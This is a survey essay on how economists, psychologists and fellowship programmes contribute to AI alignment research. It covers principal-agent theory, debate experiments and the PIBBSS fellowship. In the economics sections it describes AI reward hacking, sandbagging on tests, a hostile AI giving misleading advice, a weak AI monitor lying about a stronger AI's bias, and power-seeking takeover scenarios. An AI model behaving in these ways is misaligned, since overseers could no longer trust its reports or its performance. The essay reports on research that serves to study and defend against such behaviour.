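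A researcher's department is also a poor guide to how close their work is to alignment. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, who helped write the position paper, work in philosophy departments but study voting rules, so they were probably closer to this problem than most computer scientists were. In recruiting, experience with a mathematically similar problem may matter more than discipline.

These researchers also needed little persuading. Ge and colleagues acknowledge grants from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, and a professor of computer science can write about RLHF without changing jobs or fields. An alignment funder who had paid them to move might have paid for work they would have done anyway. Without prompting, theorists are less likely to test their rules on large reward models and real raters, in collaboration with the engineers who train those models.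 Funding such tests would probably add more than funding another theorem.

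## Economists in alignment research

Economists have long studied how to get someone else to do a job properly, and alignment researchers borrowed their terms early. For years the result was mostly analogies and a few isolated models. Economic theorists have recently begun to publish formal work on misaligned AI, but many more economists study how AI affects jobs and growth.

### Paying for part of a job

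In a principal-agent problem, a principal delegates a task to an agent who wants something different or knows something the principal doesn't. For example, an employer who can't watch a worker all day might pay by results, but this can go wrong if the employer can measure only part of the job.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem in 1991. In a simple version, an agent divides effort between two tasks. Effort on the first, $e_1$, earns $b$ per unit, effort on the second, $e_2$, earns nothing, and the cost is half the square of the total. The agent's gain is

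$$b\,e_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2)^2$$

Effort on the second task adds to the cost and earns nothing, so the agent chooses $e_2 = 0$. Another unit of effort on the first task then earns $b$ and costs $e_1$, so the agent stops at $e_1 = b$. Raising $b$ from 4 to 6 raises $e_1$ from 4 to 6, but $e_2$ stays at 0.

When only part of a job can be measured, rewarding that part can be worse than rewarding nothing. Suppose a teacher will happily work six hours a day without a bonus, divided between test preparation and creative problem-solving as the school asks. Working more or less than six hours lowers the teacher's satisfaction by half the square of the difference. If the school pays a bonus that adds 1 to the teacher's satisfaction for each hour of test preparation, the teacher works seven hours and spends them all on test preparation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell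 and Hadfield (2018) cite Holmström and Milgrom's example of teaching as a job where a fixed salary may be better, and suggest that developers of self-driving cars might have to reward speed less than they could because cooperation with other drivers is hard to reward.

A reward model that scores how convincing an answer sounds, but not whether it is true, creates the same problem. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the comparison into a calculation. For each quality a developer wants, they define a distortion index:

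$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda)$$

Here $w_i$ is how much the developer values quality $i$, $r_i$ is that quality's weight in the reward model, and $\lambda$ is how far the reward, rather than the developer's real aim, drives the AI's behaviour. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, the developer values three qualities at 1 each, and the reward model's weights are 1.6 for pleasing the user, 0.4 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. The indices are then 1.3, 0.7 and 0.5, so if all three qualities are equally easy to improve, the AI will put the most effort into pleasing the user.

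An employer can rarely calculate such weights for a human worker. A developer can often extract $r_i$ from the reward model, but still has to estimate $w_i$ and $\lambda$. Because effort is limited, whether a quality gets too much of it also depends on the other indices. Wang and Huang's conclusion that an index above 1 means too much effort is therefore unreliable, although ranking qualities by index is reliable under their assumptions. With indices of 3, 1.2 and 0.5, and quality that grows with the square root of effort, the second quality would get about 13% of the effort instead of the ideal third.

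Wang and Huang also predict that the problem will get worse as AI agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If half the pairs interact, a developer has at least 33 qualities to check for an agent with 10 tools, and at least 115 for one with 20. Wang and Huang offer a method and a testable prediction, but they support them with proofs instead of experiments.

### Contracts that leave things out

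The economists' other main idea is incomplete contracting, which holds that no contract can list every case that might arise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, who works in law and economics, argued that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't foresee everything, specifying details takes a lot of work, and some goals can't be specified with known techniques.

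"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases would still walk around it. The worker knows that an employer, a court or other people would object to the breakage, so law and custom fill the gap in the contract.

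Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that any robust solution to alignment would need AI systems that can work out what a society would approve of in a given case. They didn't propose programming a list of customs into the robot, because breaking the vase might be the right choice if the boxes held medical equipment for urgent treatment.

They also suggested some mechanisms, such as treating an AI's willingness to ask for human input as a possible sign of alignment. Letting a human overrule a decision is worse for a misaligned AI than for an aligned one. But they acknowledged that a misaligned AI could ask only about decisions where it expected to agree with the human.

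The paper mainly gave alignment researchers a vocabulary and a list of questions. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls it "mostly a conceptual framework" and sets out a principal-agent problem that a developer can solve to adjust a model's answers while the model is in use. Language models have learned much of the common sense in the vase example from human writing, without contract theory. A harder question is whether a capable system will respect unwritten terms when breaking them would earn it more reward.

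### Would a self-improving AI hold back?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans derived a prediction from Bostrom's story of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it. He modelled this as a "jungle economy", in which the strong take from the weak instead of trading with them. In this model, the AI takes everything if it is stronger than every human and can always use more resources.

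Gans then asked how the AI would become so strong. He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI built to gain power. The paperclip AI would then face the same problem as its human makers, because a power-seeking AI would be stronger than it and would keep the resources for itself instead of making paperclips. The paperclip AI would therefore refuse to switch it on, though it would still use research AIs that couldn't seize anything.

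The prediction depends almost entirely on the first assumption. Gans acknowledged that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, and said AI researchers and philosophers should study whether it can. The danger also returns if the AI is better than humans at aligning its successors, though Gans doubted that it would be. The argument also doesn't rule out a person building a power-seeking AI directly. It is mainly useful for showing that some takeover stories rest on the assumption that the AI has solved its own alignment problem.

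### What agency models leave out

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue imperfect goals and gradually gain influence until humans lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used principal-agent theory to reply that this scenario doesn't fit what economists know about agents.

Economists measure part of the cost of delegation as agency rent, the extra that an agent can extract because the principal lacks information. Suppose a contractor can do a job for either $60 or $80, and the customer can't tell which. To be sure of getting the job done, the customer has to offer $80, so a contractor who can do it for $60 keeps a rent of $20. Hanson thought Christiano's story required enormous rents, whereas rents in economic models are usually modest.

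Carlier and Davidson checked this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) by searching the literature and consulting economists. They concluded that existing models neither support nor undermine Christiano's story. AI agents could collect ordinary rents for years and then use them to take control, and the models would not capture this because they measure only the size of the rents.

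They also identified assumptions that make the models hard to apply to AI:

- The principal usually knows every action the agent could take, which rules out catastrophic surprises from the start.
- The principal is rarely less capable than the agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational of the two.
- Courts enforce contracts. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong had made this objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*.
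- Small changes to a model can reverse its conclusions, so results for one kind of job may not apply to another.

Hanson answered that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show it. This is a fair demand, but models of human employees still aren't evidence about AI. Another reader noted that Carlier and Davidson hadn't described how they searched, so their report of finding only two papers is hard to check.

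Their post offered no method or prediction, but it showed that economic knowledge doesn't automatically apply to AI, as the case for recruiting economists requires it to. It also identified a useful question for economists: how large a rent AI agents can extract as their tasks become more complex and harder to monitor.

### Whose goals an AI serves

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguished direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. A company might build a recommendation system that keeps people on its site, as intended, but also makes politics more polarised. If the company knows this and carries on, the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

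When an AI system harms people other than its operator, economists call the harm an externality. Better training can't remove it if the operator is getting what they want, so Korinek and Balwit argued that social alignment needs laws, norms and other forms of governance. They required AI systems to respect only the choices on which nearly everyone agrees.

They also explained how alignment differs from the usual principal-agent problem. Economists normally take the agent's goals as given and look for incentives that will change its behaviour, whereas AI developers can try to shape the goals themselves. The paper's contribution is a practical vocabulary for separating failures that engineers could fix from those that need a regulator.

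### The search for problems economists could take up

Some alignment researchers tried to make it easier for economists to contribute. One forum post proposed a collection of alignment problems that economists could work on without learning machine learning. Its author had spoken to economists who were interested but saw the subject as a career risk. The post's ideal problem would be publishable in an economics journal, quick to explain and slow to solve, and need not concern human extinction. A commenter objected that these conditions together would tend to select unimportant problems.

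In 2022 Rubi, an economics doctoral student, tried to train people in both AI safety and mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested people to produce a desired outcome. In *Announcing Mechanism Design for AI Safety Reading Group*, Rubi blamed the lack of progress on a shortage of people who knew both fields and of "shovel-ready problems". The group planned to meet weekly for twelve weeks, with about eight hours of work a week, and then write a research agenda.

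A public list of problems came out in August 2025, when Cecilia Wood, who had reviewed a draft of the reading group's announcement, posted *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). One problem starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed that if a principal doesn't know what an agent can do, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of the output. His proof assumes that the agent can't do the principal severe harm, and the problem is to find the best arrangement without that assumption. An economist could start on this with little knowledge of machine learning, and it is plainly important to alignment, so the commenter's objection doesn't hold for every problem.

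### What theorists have produced since 2025

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how much information to give an AI that might be trying to do harm. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. A doctor gives the AI new information that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks which group to treat. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, an honest AI identifies them all. A hostile AI could instead report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie matches what the doctor already knows, and the doctor treats the larger group, none of whom benefit.

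The solution is to limit how many decisions the AI can influence. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can single out only a particular 1% of patients, it can cause at most 1% to receive the wrong treatment. Fudenberg and Liang found that the doctor should reveal information that identifies small groups with a high need for treatment, but not information that distinguishes among the other patients. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) takes a similar approach to unreliable advice and finds that a decision-maker should limit the influence of an AI's most extreme reports.

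*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) is the most ambitious work. It assumes that the designer knows neither what an AI wants nor what it can do. Such models usually assume that the designer knows which actions are available to the AI. Here, the designer has only a complete list of the actions that might be. One of the paper's examples is sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does badly on a test. An AI can understate its abilities this way but can't overstate them.

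In the model, whether testing helps depends on whether more capable AIs are better or worse aligned. If they are better aligned, the designer can give wider permissions to AIs that do well on tests, and a strong AI has no reason to hide its ability. If they are worse aligned, the designer would want to restrict them more, so they would pretend to be weak. The designer can then do no better than give every AI the same permissions.

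Bergemann and colleagues also asked whether a weak AI could supervise a stronger one when neither is fully aligned. Suppose the ideal action is 0.5, but the strong AI's bias leads it to choose 0.8. A penalty of 0.6 per unit of action would bring it back to 0.5. The weak AI knows the strong AI's bias and sets the penalty, but its own bias makes it prefer 0.6. By reporting the strong AI's bias as 0.2 instead of 0.3, it could set a penalty of 0.4, which would lead the strong AI to choose 0.6.

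The designer can prevent this by making the monitor choose from a menu of rewards, each of which also makes certain extreme actions attractive to the strong AI if the monitor has lied. With one such menu, understating the bias by 0.1 would lead the strong AI to take an extreme action in 10% of cases. The monitor's expected loss would rise from 0.01 to about 0.056, so the monitor does better by telling the truth.

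This method is only theoretical, and it requires the monitor to know the strong AI's bias exactly. An honest monitor that underestimated the bias by 0.1 would trigger the same extreme actions as a dishonest one, which would be dangerous when supervising a powerful system. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples stylised and hope they will lead to empirical work.

A third group of papers studies contracts for AI services. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes economic models in which an AI chooses how many tokens (units of text) to use on a task, and another that treats alignment as deterrence by an expensive auditor. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that such contracts could help with alignment if AI agents maximise money, but acknowledges that this assumption partly conflates the agents with the companies that sell them. The assumption suits a provider that might secretly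 use a cheaper model, but it is much less suitable for an AI that has learned an unintended goal in training, since that AI may not care about its provider's income.

### Why more economists study jobs and growth

RePEc, an index of economics research, publishes a list of new papers on AI, usually every week. *nep-ain New Economics Papers* (2026) listed 17 papers in its 23 February issue and 26 in its 13 July issue. If those issues are typical, the list includes about 1,000 papers a year. Their subjects include jobs, growth, finance and the electricity that data centres use. A few are closer to alignment, such as a July paper on AI sycophancy. The total covers all these subjects, not just labour and growth, but it shows how much other work economists are doing on AI. Fudenberg and Liang wrote in 2025 that economic theory "has only recently started" to study misalignment, and they described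 just one earlier paper.

Journal incentives are one likely reason. Gans released his paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2018 but didn't publish it in a journal until 2026, when it appeared in *AI & Society*, which isn't an economics journal. One paper's history is weak evidence, because referees may have disliked the argument. But it fits the pivot penalty and what economists told the forum post's author. A labour economist who writes about AI and jobs can keep the same methods, sources and journals, whereas one who moves into alignment may have to replace all three.

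The availability of data probably affects which topics empirical economists study. They can study AI's effects with employment records, surveys and national accounts, and funders support better measurement, as Schmidt Sciences does through a project at the NBER. Alignment has fewer ready-made datasets, though economists could create some by experimenting on public models, as Phelps and Ranson did when they ran principal-agent games with language models. Theorists don't need data, so a shortage of it can't explain why they also started late.

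For theorists, poorly fitting assumptions are a better explanation. An economist who applied a standard model in 2020 would have had to assume away most of what worries alignment researchers. Bergemann and colleagues have since shown that theorists can relax some standard assumptions and still prove results. The poor fit therefore made the work harder but not impossible, and career incentives probably explain more of the difference across economics as a whole.

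### Influence without much practice

Economists have produced a small but growing body of alignment research, most of it theoretical. Alignment researchers have widely adopted terms from economics. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that mechanism design already had definitions for some of the newer terms for AI deception. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) credits economic ideas with supporting practical methods, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what a person wants while helping them. But computer scientists developed that method, so it is better evidence for borrowing from economics than for recruiting economists.

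There is little sign that the recent theory has changed how developers train or test models. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review from November, forecasts with medium confidence that contract theory and social choice will enter alignment practice between 2026 and 2030. Revealed preference theory entered much earlier, but machine-learning researchers imported it themselves.

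Few economists have made alignment their career. Andrew Koh lists positions at both Columbia and Google DeepMind, but Bergemann, Morris, Fudenberg and Liang are established academics who can write about AI without leaving economics. Others have since worked on different questions. *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* (Gans, 2023) is about competition between AI companies, and Korinek's two papers in RePEc's *Report NEP-AIN-2026-05-25* (2026) are about measuring AI in economic statistics. A well-chosen problem may be enough to get a theorist with a secure job to write a paper, but someone still has to test the result on a real model, and economists have little professional reason to do that.

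## Psychologists and other social scientists in alignment research

Economists' recent theories of misaligned AI still need testing. Experimental psychologists test ideas on people, which is what Irving and Askell asked for in 2019. Researchers have since run several of the experiments they wanted. In these experiments, debate often helped people judge more accurately, though sometimes only modestly. Much of the work came from computing and AI groups.

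### Why debate depends on the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. A model argues against a copy of itself before a human judge, and training reinforces the kinds of argument that persuade the judge. Developers could train a reward model to imitate the judges, as in RLHF, so people wouldn't need to read every debate.

Suppose one copy suggests a holiday in Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first copy points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first copy has no answer, the judge chooses Bali after checking one short line of argument instead of every fact about both places. This works only if the debaters are skilled enough to raise the strongest objections.

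In theory, perfect debaters could lead a judge to the right answer on questions far too hard for the judge to solve alone. But the judge still has to assess the final step correctly. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell guessed that debate would correct the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the mistakes of those below it. They didn't know which side of the threshold most people were on.

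### OpenAI's trials in 2019

OpenAI researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and continued to meet its leaders regularly. Later that year, an OpenAI team began testing debate with people in all three roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what happened.

Two people who understood physics debated questions from a book of physics puzzles, one honestly and one dishonestly, before a judge who didn't understand the physics. One question asked whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts.

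The team first planned a conventional experiment in which many online workers would read transcripts. It would compare their accuracy with two baselines, their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The team worried that online workers would rush and switched to more capable judges, but debate still didn't work reliably, even when judges spent about an hour on it. The team then dropped the statistical comparison and set a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes.

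Dishonest debaters won in several ways. One pretended not to understand a question about the ice's density and asked a different question back. When the team made debaters focus on one claim at a time, the liars changed what they said they had meant. The team solved this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so a liar who has changed position will contradict it. Developers can copy an AI system, but the human trials could only imitate this with teams of two. The team had not yet solved another problem, in which a liar presents an argument so large that the honest debater can't find the error.

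These trials complicate the claim that alignment needs specialists in human experiments. Elizabeth Barnes, who had by then stopped working on debate, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for them. Yet they revealed weaknesses that a careful measurement of average accuracy could have missed. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, credits them with exposing flaws in debate and invites researchers to test cross-examination again.

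At least one member of the team, Long Ouyang, has a doctorate in cognitive psychology, according to his speaker biography for Scale AI's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022). It is unclear from the biography whether OpenAI hired him as a result of its call for social scientists.

### Does debate help people judge?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier controlled tests of debate. In the first tests, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) then found that debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

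Julian Michael described the 2023 study in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories, and debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. They compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser stands in for RLHF, in which a person hears only the model's side. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

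Newer studies test whether debate can correct people who start with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. The participants judged claims about the disease, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

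In both studies, AI models did the arguing and people chose between two answers:

| Study | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both judges with mainstream beliefs and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues write that it helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is the gap between debate and the single adviser. The gap was wider among mainstream judges because the adviser made them less accurate, whereas sceptics improved somewhat with either method. A single adviser arguing for a falsehood changed the minds of about half the judges who had started with the right answer,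 which is worrying for any training method that relies on one-sided answers.

The later study's larger gain is less certain than it looks. Of the 92 judges in the debate group, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. They started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could be a return towards chance. The group with a single adviser started at about 51%, so a return towards chance could not have raised its score. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could easily be luck with groups of 92 and 80 people. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but accuracy on those questions was not significantly better than chance.

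These results are well short of the 90% that OpenAI's team wanted. The models also hadn't been trained to win debates, so the experiments can't show what would happen if they learned which arguments persuade people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical techniques shifted 369 people's verdicts by 8.6 points on average towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. They had selected debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect in ordinary debates may be smaller. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help people judge an AI they know is usually right.

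Human judgement would matter less if developers replaced the judge with another model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training a model through debate before a weaker AI judge reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But the researchers expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Debate also doesn't reliably make AI judges more accurate. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance.

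### Judging in groups

Irving and Askell asked whether groups would judge better than individuals. Konstantinos Voudouris, who has a doctorate in psychology and works on alignment at the UK AI Security Institute, has helped turn that question into a specific design. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots and proposes a jury as a partial remedy.

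A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is right 61% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 66% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it will still be right only 61% of the time. On a question that only 40% of people get right, the majority of three independent judges will be right just 35% of the time, so a jury can make a common error more likely.

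Carro and colleagues tested juries by grouping people who had read debates and combining their answers. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of this improvement came from the debate itself, because individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Compared with those individuals, majority voting was about 1 percentage point more accurate and confidence-weighted voting about 4.

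Carro and colleagues found that letting people discuss the debate in small groups did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, although only 28% of judgements met that threshold. The researchers call their jury results preliminary, but if they hold up, developers could collect separate votes and ask how confident each judge is, which is cheaper than organising discussions.

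### Who ran the experiments

Computing researchers have learned many of the methods that Irving and Askell hoped social scientists would bring. Carro and colleagues list mostly computing and AI affiliations, plus two neuroscience laboratories and no psychology department. But they calculated in advance how many participants they needed, showed each person only one debate, and corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Liu and colleagues publicly registered their plan before running their study. Affiliations don't show what people studied, so some of these researchers may have trained in psychology, as Ouyang did.

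The interpretation is the weaker part of these studies. Carro and colleagues emphasise that one group improved significantly and another did not, but that doesn't show that the groups differed significantly from each other. They also treat an inconclusive result as a sign that learning transferred. A specialist in experimental design might have objected to both, though psychologists make the same mistakes. The evidence suggests that alignment researchers can run experiments on people without recruiting specialists, and that specialists may add more by proposing what to test, as Voudouris did with juries.

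### Who defines the problem

Some social scientists are reluctant to contribute because engineers have already decided what the problem is. The forum post *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, by a computational cognitive scientist, says that experiments in which human participants imitate AI systems sounded unappealing because they are "not really about understanding how humans work". This may be one reason fellowships have struggled to attract social theorists.

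Hadfield and colleagues make a more fundamental criticism. They argue that developers can't achieve alignment by training a system on a fixed set of preferences, without the markets, laws and political processes that societies also rely on. A researcher who agrees might want to study the institutions around an AI developer, and would find little to do in an experiment on whether judges can spot a false claim about physics.

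The UK agenda shows how much engineers can settle in advance. Its main problem is how to help people recognise the quality of a model's outputs, and it assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could know in principle. That assumption is reasonable for computer code but much harder to defend for a question about abortion or immigration, where people may disagree even when they know all the facts.

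One reply is that researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether debate works at all. Another is that this is already a social science problem. The agenda points out that representative democracy also requires people to supervise representatives who know more than they do. Irving and Askell had asked for help deciding which experiments to run.

A newer reply is to let social scientists help choose the questions. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues proposed a half-day workshop where cognitive scientists would do this. Its first question is what the target of alignment should be, since people's values depend on context and change over time. Another is how talking to AI systems changes what people value. These questions partly answer the objection, but a workshop can't show whether developers would accept a different definition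 of the problem. For now, the objection is strongest where values are disputed, because the debate experiments measured success against known facts.

### More experiments than jobs

The call for social scientists has influenced other researchers, though mostly people who already worked on alignment. Slides from a talk, *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), list Irving and Askell's paper among the main sources for a research programme on debate, and the UK agenda takes many of its questions from the paper.

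There is much less evidence that companies have changed how they train models. According to the workshop proposal, cognitive science has had "a limited role" in how developers build the most advanced systems. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, argues that researchers have still barely examined the human judgements on which alignment training depends.

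Ouyang, who has a doctorate in psychology, is an important exception. He was the lead author of the InstructGPT paper, which used RLHF to make a language model follow instructions, so at least one person trained in psychology helped develop the method. But he did this as a machine-learning researcher, and his doctorate doesn't show that the work succeeded because of his knowledge of psychology.

Few careers seem to have followed. The cognitive scientist who wrote the forum post guessed that there were zero to two jobs a year of the kind Irving and Askell had described, and that these would suit people with doctorates who could already program. An applicant for one such job at DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on people. This is a single second-hand account, but it suggests that employers preferred psychologists who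 already knew much of computer science. Similarly, the voting theorists who moved into alignment most easily were often already computer scientists.

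## Fellowships that train researchers from other fields

Many alignment jobs require machine learning skills, so researchers from other disciplines usually need some training to qualify. PIBBSS, which began in 2022, is the longest-running fellowship that trains them. Its organisers report useful research and several career changes, but nobody has compared its fellows with similar people who didn't take part.

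### The first PIBBSS fellowship

The founders of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) thought that people who study brains, ecosystems and societies know things about intelligent behaviour that could help make AI safe. In summer 2022 they matched 20 fellows with 14 alignment researchers for twelve weeks. PIBBSS counted roughly five from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science.

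A six-week reading group introduced the fellows to AI risk before they started. Each received $3,000 a month, so the stipends cost about $180,000 in total, not counting travel, retreats and staff.

Afterwards, the organisers estimated that:

- 6–10 fellows had made interesting progress on a promising line of research
- 11–15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment
- the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment before
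- three to five long-term collaborations had begun.

Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done otherwise, and six of the eight said it was better. If the four who didn't answer all thought it was a worse use of their time, the share who found it at least as good would fall from 80% to 57%.

The organisers acknowledged that fellows produced too little that other researchers could read by the end of the summer. One cause was academic incentives, which led some fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have reached alignment researchers sooner. Fellows who tried to apply ideas such as natural selection to the training of current AI models needed more machine learning than the organisers had managed to teach them.

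The third problem was recruitment. Many philosophers, physicists and neuroscientists applied, but few legal theorists, political theorists or institutional economists did. The organisers had also worried that people from distant disciplines wouldn't stay in alignment. They saw no sign of this, but said it was largely too early to tell.

### Why fellows keep writing for their old discipline

Established scholars face similar pressures when they retrain in other subjects. In *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research*, Leahey describes interviews with 18 humanities scholars, which she and David McBee published in 2017. The Mellon Foundation had funded the scholars to train in a second discipline. They reported that the work took longer and left gaps in their publication records.

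The scholars also found it harder to get their work accepted. They had to interest readers in two disciplines, satisfy colleagues in their first discipline and take criticism from both. One described feeling like an idiot when people judged the work by another field's standards.

McBee and Leahey asked about difficulties and interviewed no comparison group, so their interviews show which problems arise but not how common they are. Humanities scholars also tend to write alone, whereas a PIBBSS fellow has a mentor who knows the second field. But a gap in publications is probably riskier for a postdoc than for a scholar with a permanent job. A fellow who may have to return to biology or philosophy therefore has good reason to spend the summer on a journal paper, even if alignment researchers would prefer a forum post.

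### More experienced fellows

The 2023 fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The organisers brought the fellows together in Prague for six weeks, asked each for three progress reports, and ended with a public symposium. They chose people with, on average, about three more years of research experience than earlier fellows, mostly postdocs and doctoral students near the end of their degrees. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* (2024) describes the organisers as considerably more excited about this group's research. Since they had changed both the programme and the kind of person they admitted, it is impossible to tell which change helped.

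The projects varied widely. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed making AI developers strictly liable for the harm they cause and adding punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure. This would change developers' incentives rather than their training methods, so it belongs more to governance than to alignment. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, ran experiments to see what groups of language models could do that a single model couldn't.

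Cecilia Wood, who later posted the UK AI Security Institute's list of problems for economists, studied agents that can rewrite their own goals. She had already reviewed the plan for the mechanism design reading group in 2022, which suggests that the fellowship developed an existing interest.

One fellow tried to apply neuroscience methods to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Some regularities in biological brains seemed likely to hold in artificial networks too, but the methods did not transfer exactly, and some might produce nothing useful.

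In 2024, twelve fellows spent three months in a shared office in London. PIBBSS reported that this cohort was again more senior than the last, that its work was closer to publication, and that more of the work dealt with current machine-learning systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. He found that some features appear together much more often than they would if they were independent. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked on the theory of how neural networks learn. He planned to continue and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in AI safety.

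Six of eight mentors rated the results 7 out of 10 or higher. One mentor judged an interpretability paper from the programme better than about 70% of papers in that area. The paper is respectable work for a newcomer, but well short of the breakthroughs that sometimes justify recruiting outsiders. The organisers concluded that fellows needed more technical help with experiments and that future groups should cover a wider range of research.

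### The turn to statistical physics

In the second half of 2023, PIBBSS began to move from a broad mixture of projects towards more concrete research directions. In January 2024 it started hosting affiliates, researchers who received support for longer than a summer fellowship, saying it wanted more sustained research. *Opportunity Space* (Greenspan, 2025) then proposed using renormalisation, a method physicists use to work out which details of a system still matter at larger scales. The organisation renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), and in July 2026 it launched an internal research division, PIRAMID, to apply statistical physics to interpretability.

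Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because a few quantities summarise how the whole gas behaves. PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* describes the hope of finding similar summaries for neural networks, whose individual parts are too numerous and irregular to explain one by one. One team develops the theory and another builds tools for finding structure inside models.

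A third team designs artificial data to test those tools. Researchers can't check whether a tool has correctly identified a concept that a language model learned, because nobody knows the true structure of ordinary text. The team therefore generates data from percolation, a model physicists use to study how random connections form clusters. Because the researchers know the data's hierarchy in advance, they can train a network on it and see whether the tool recovers what the network learned.

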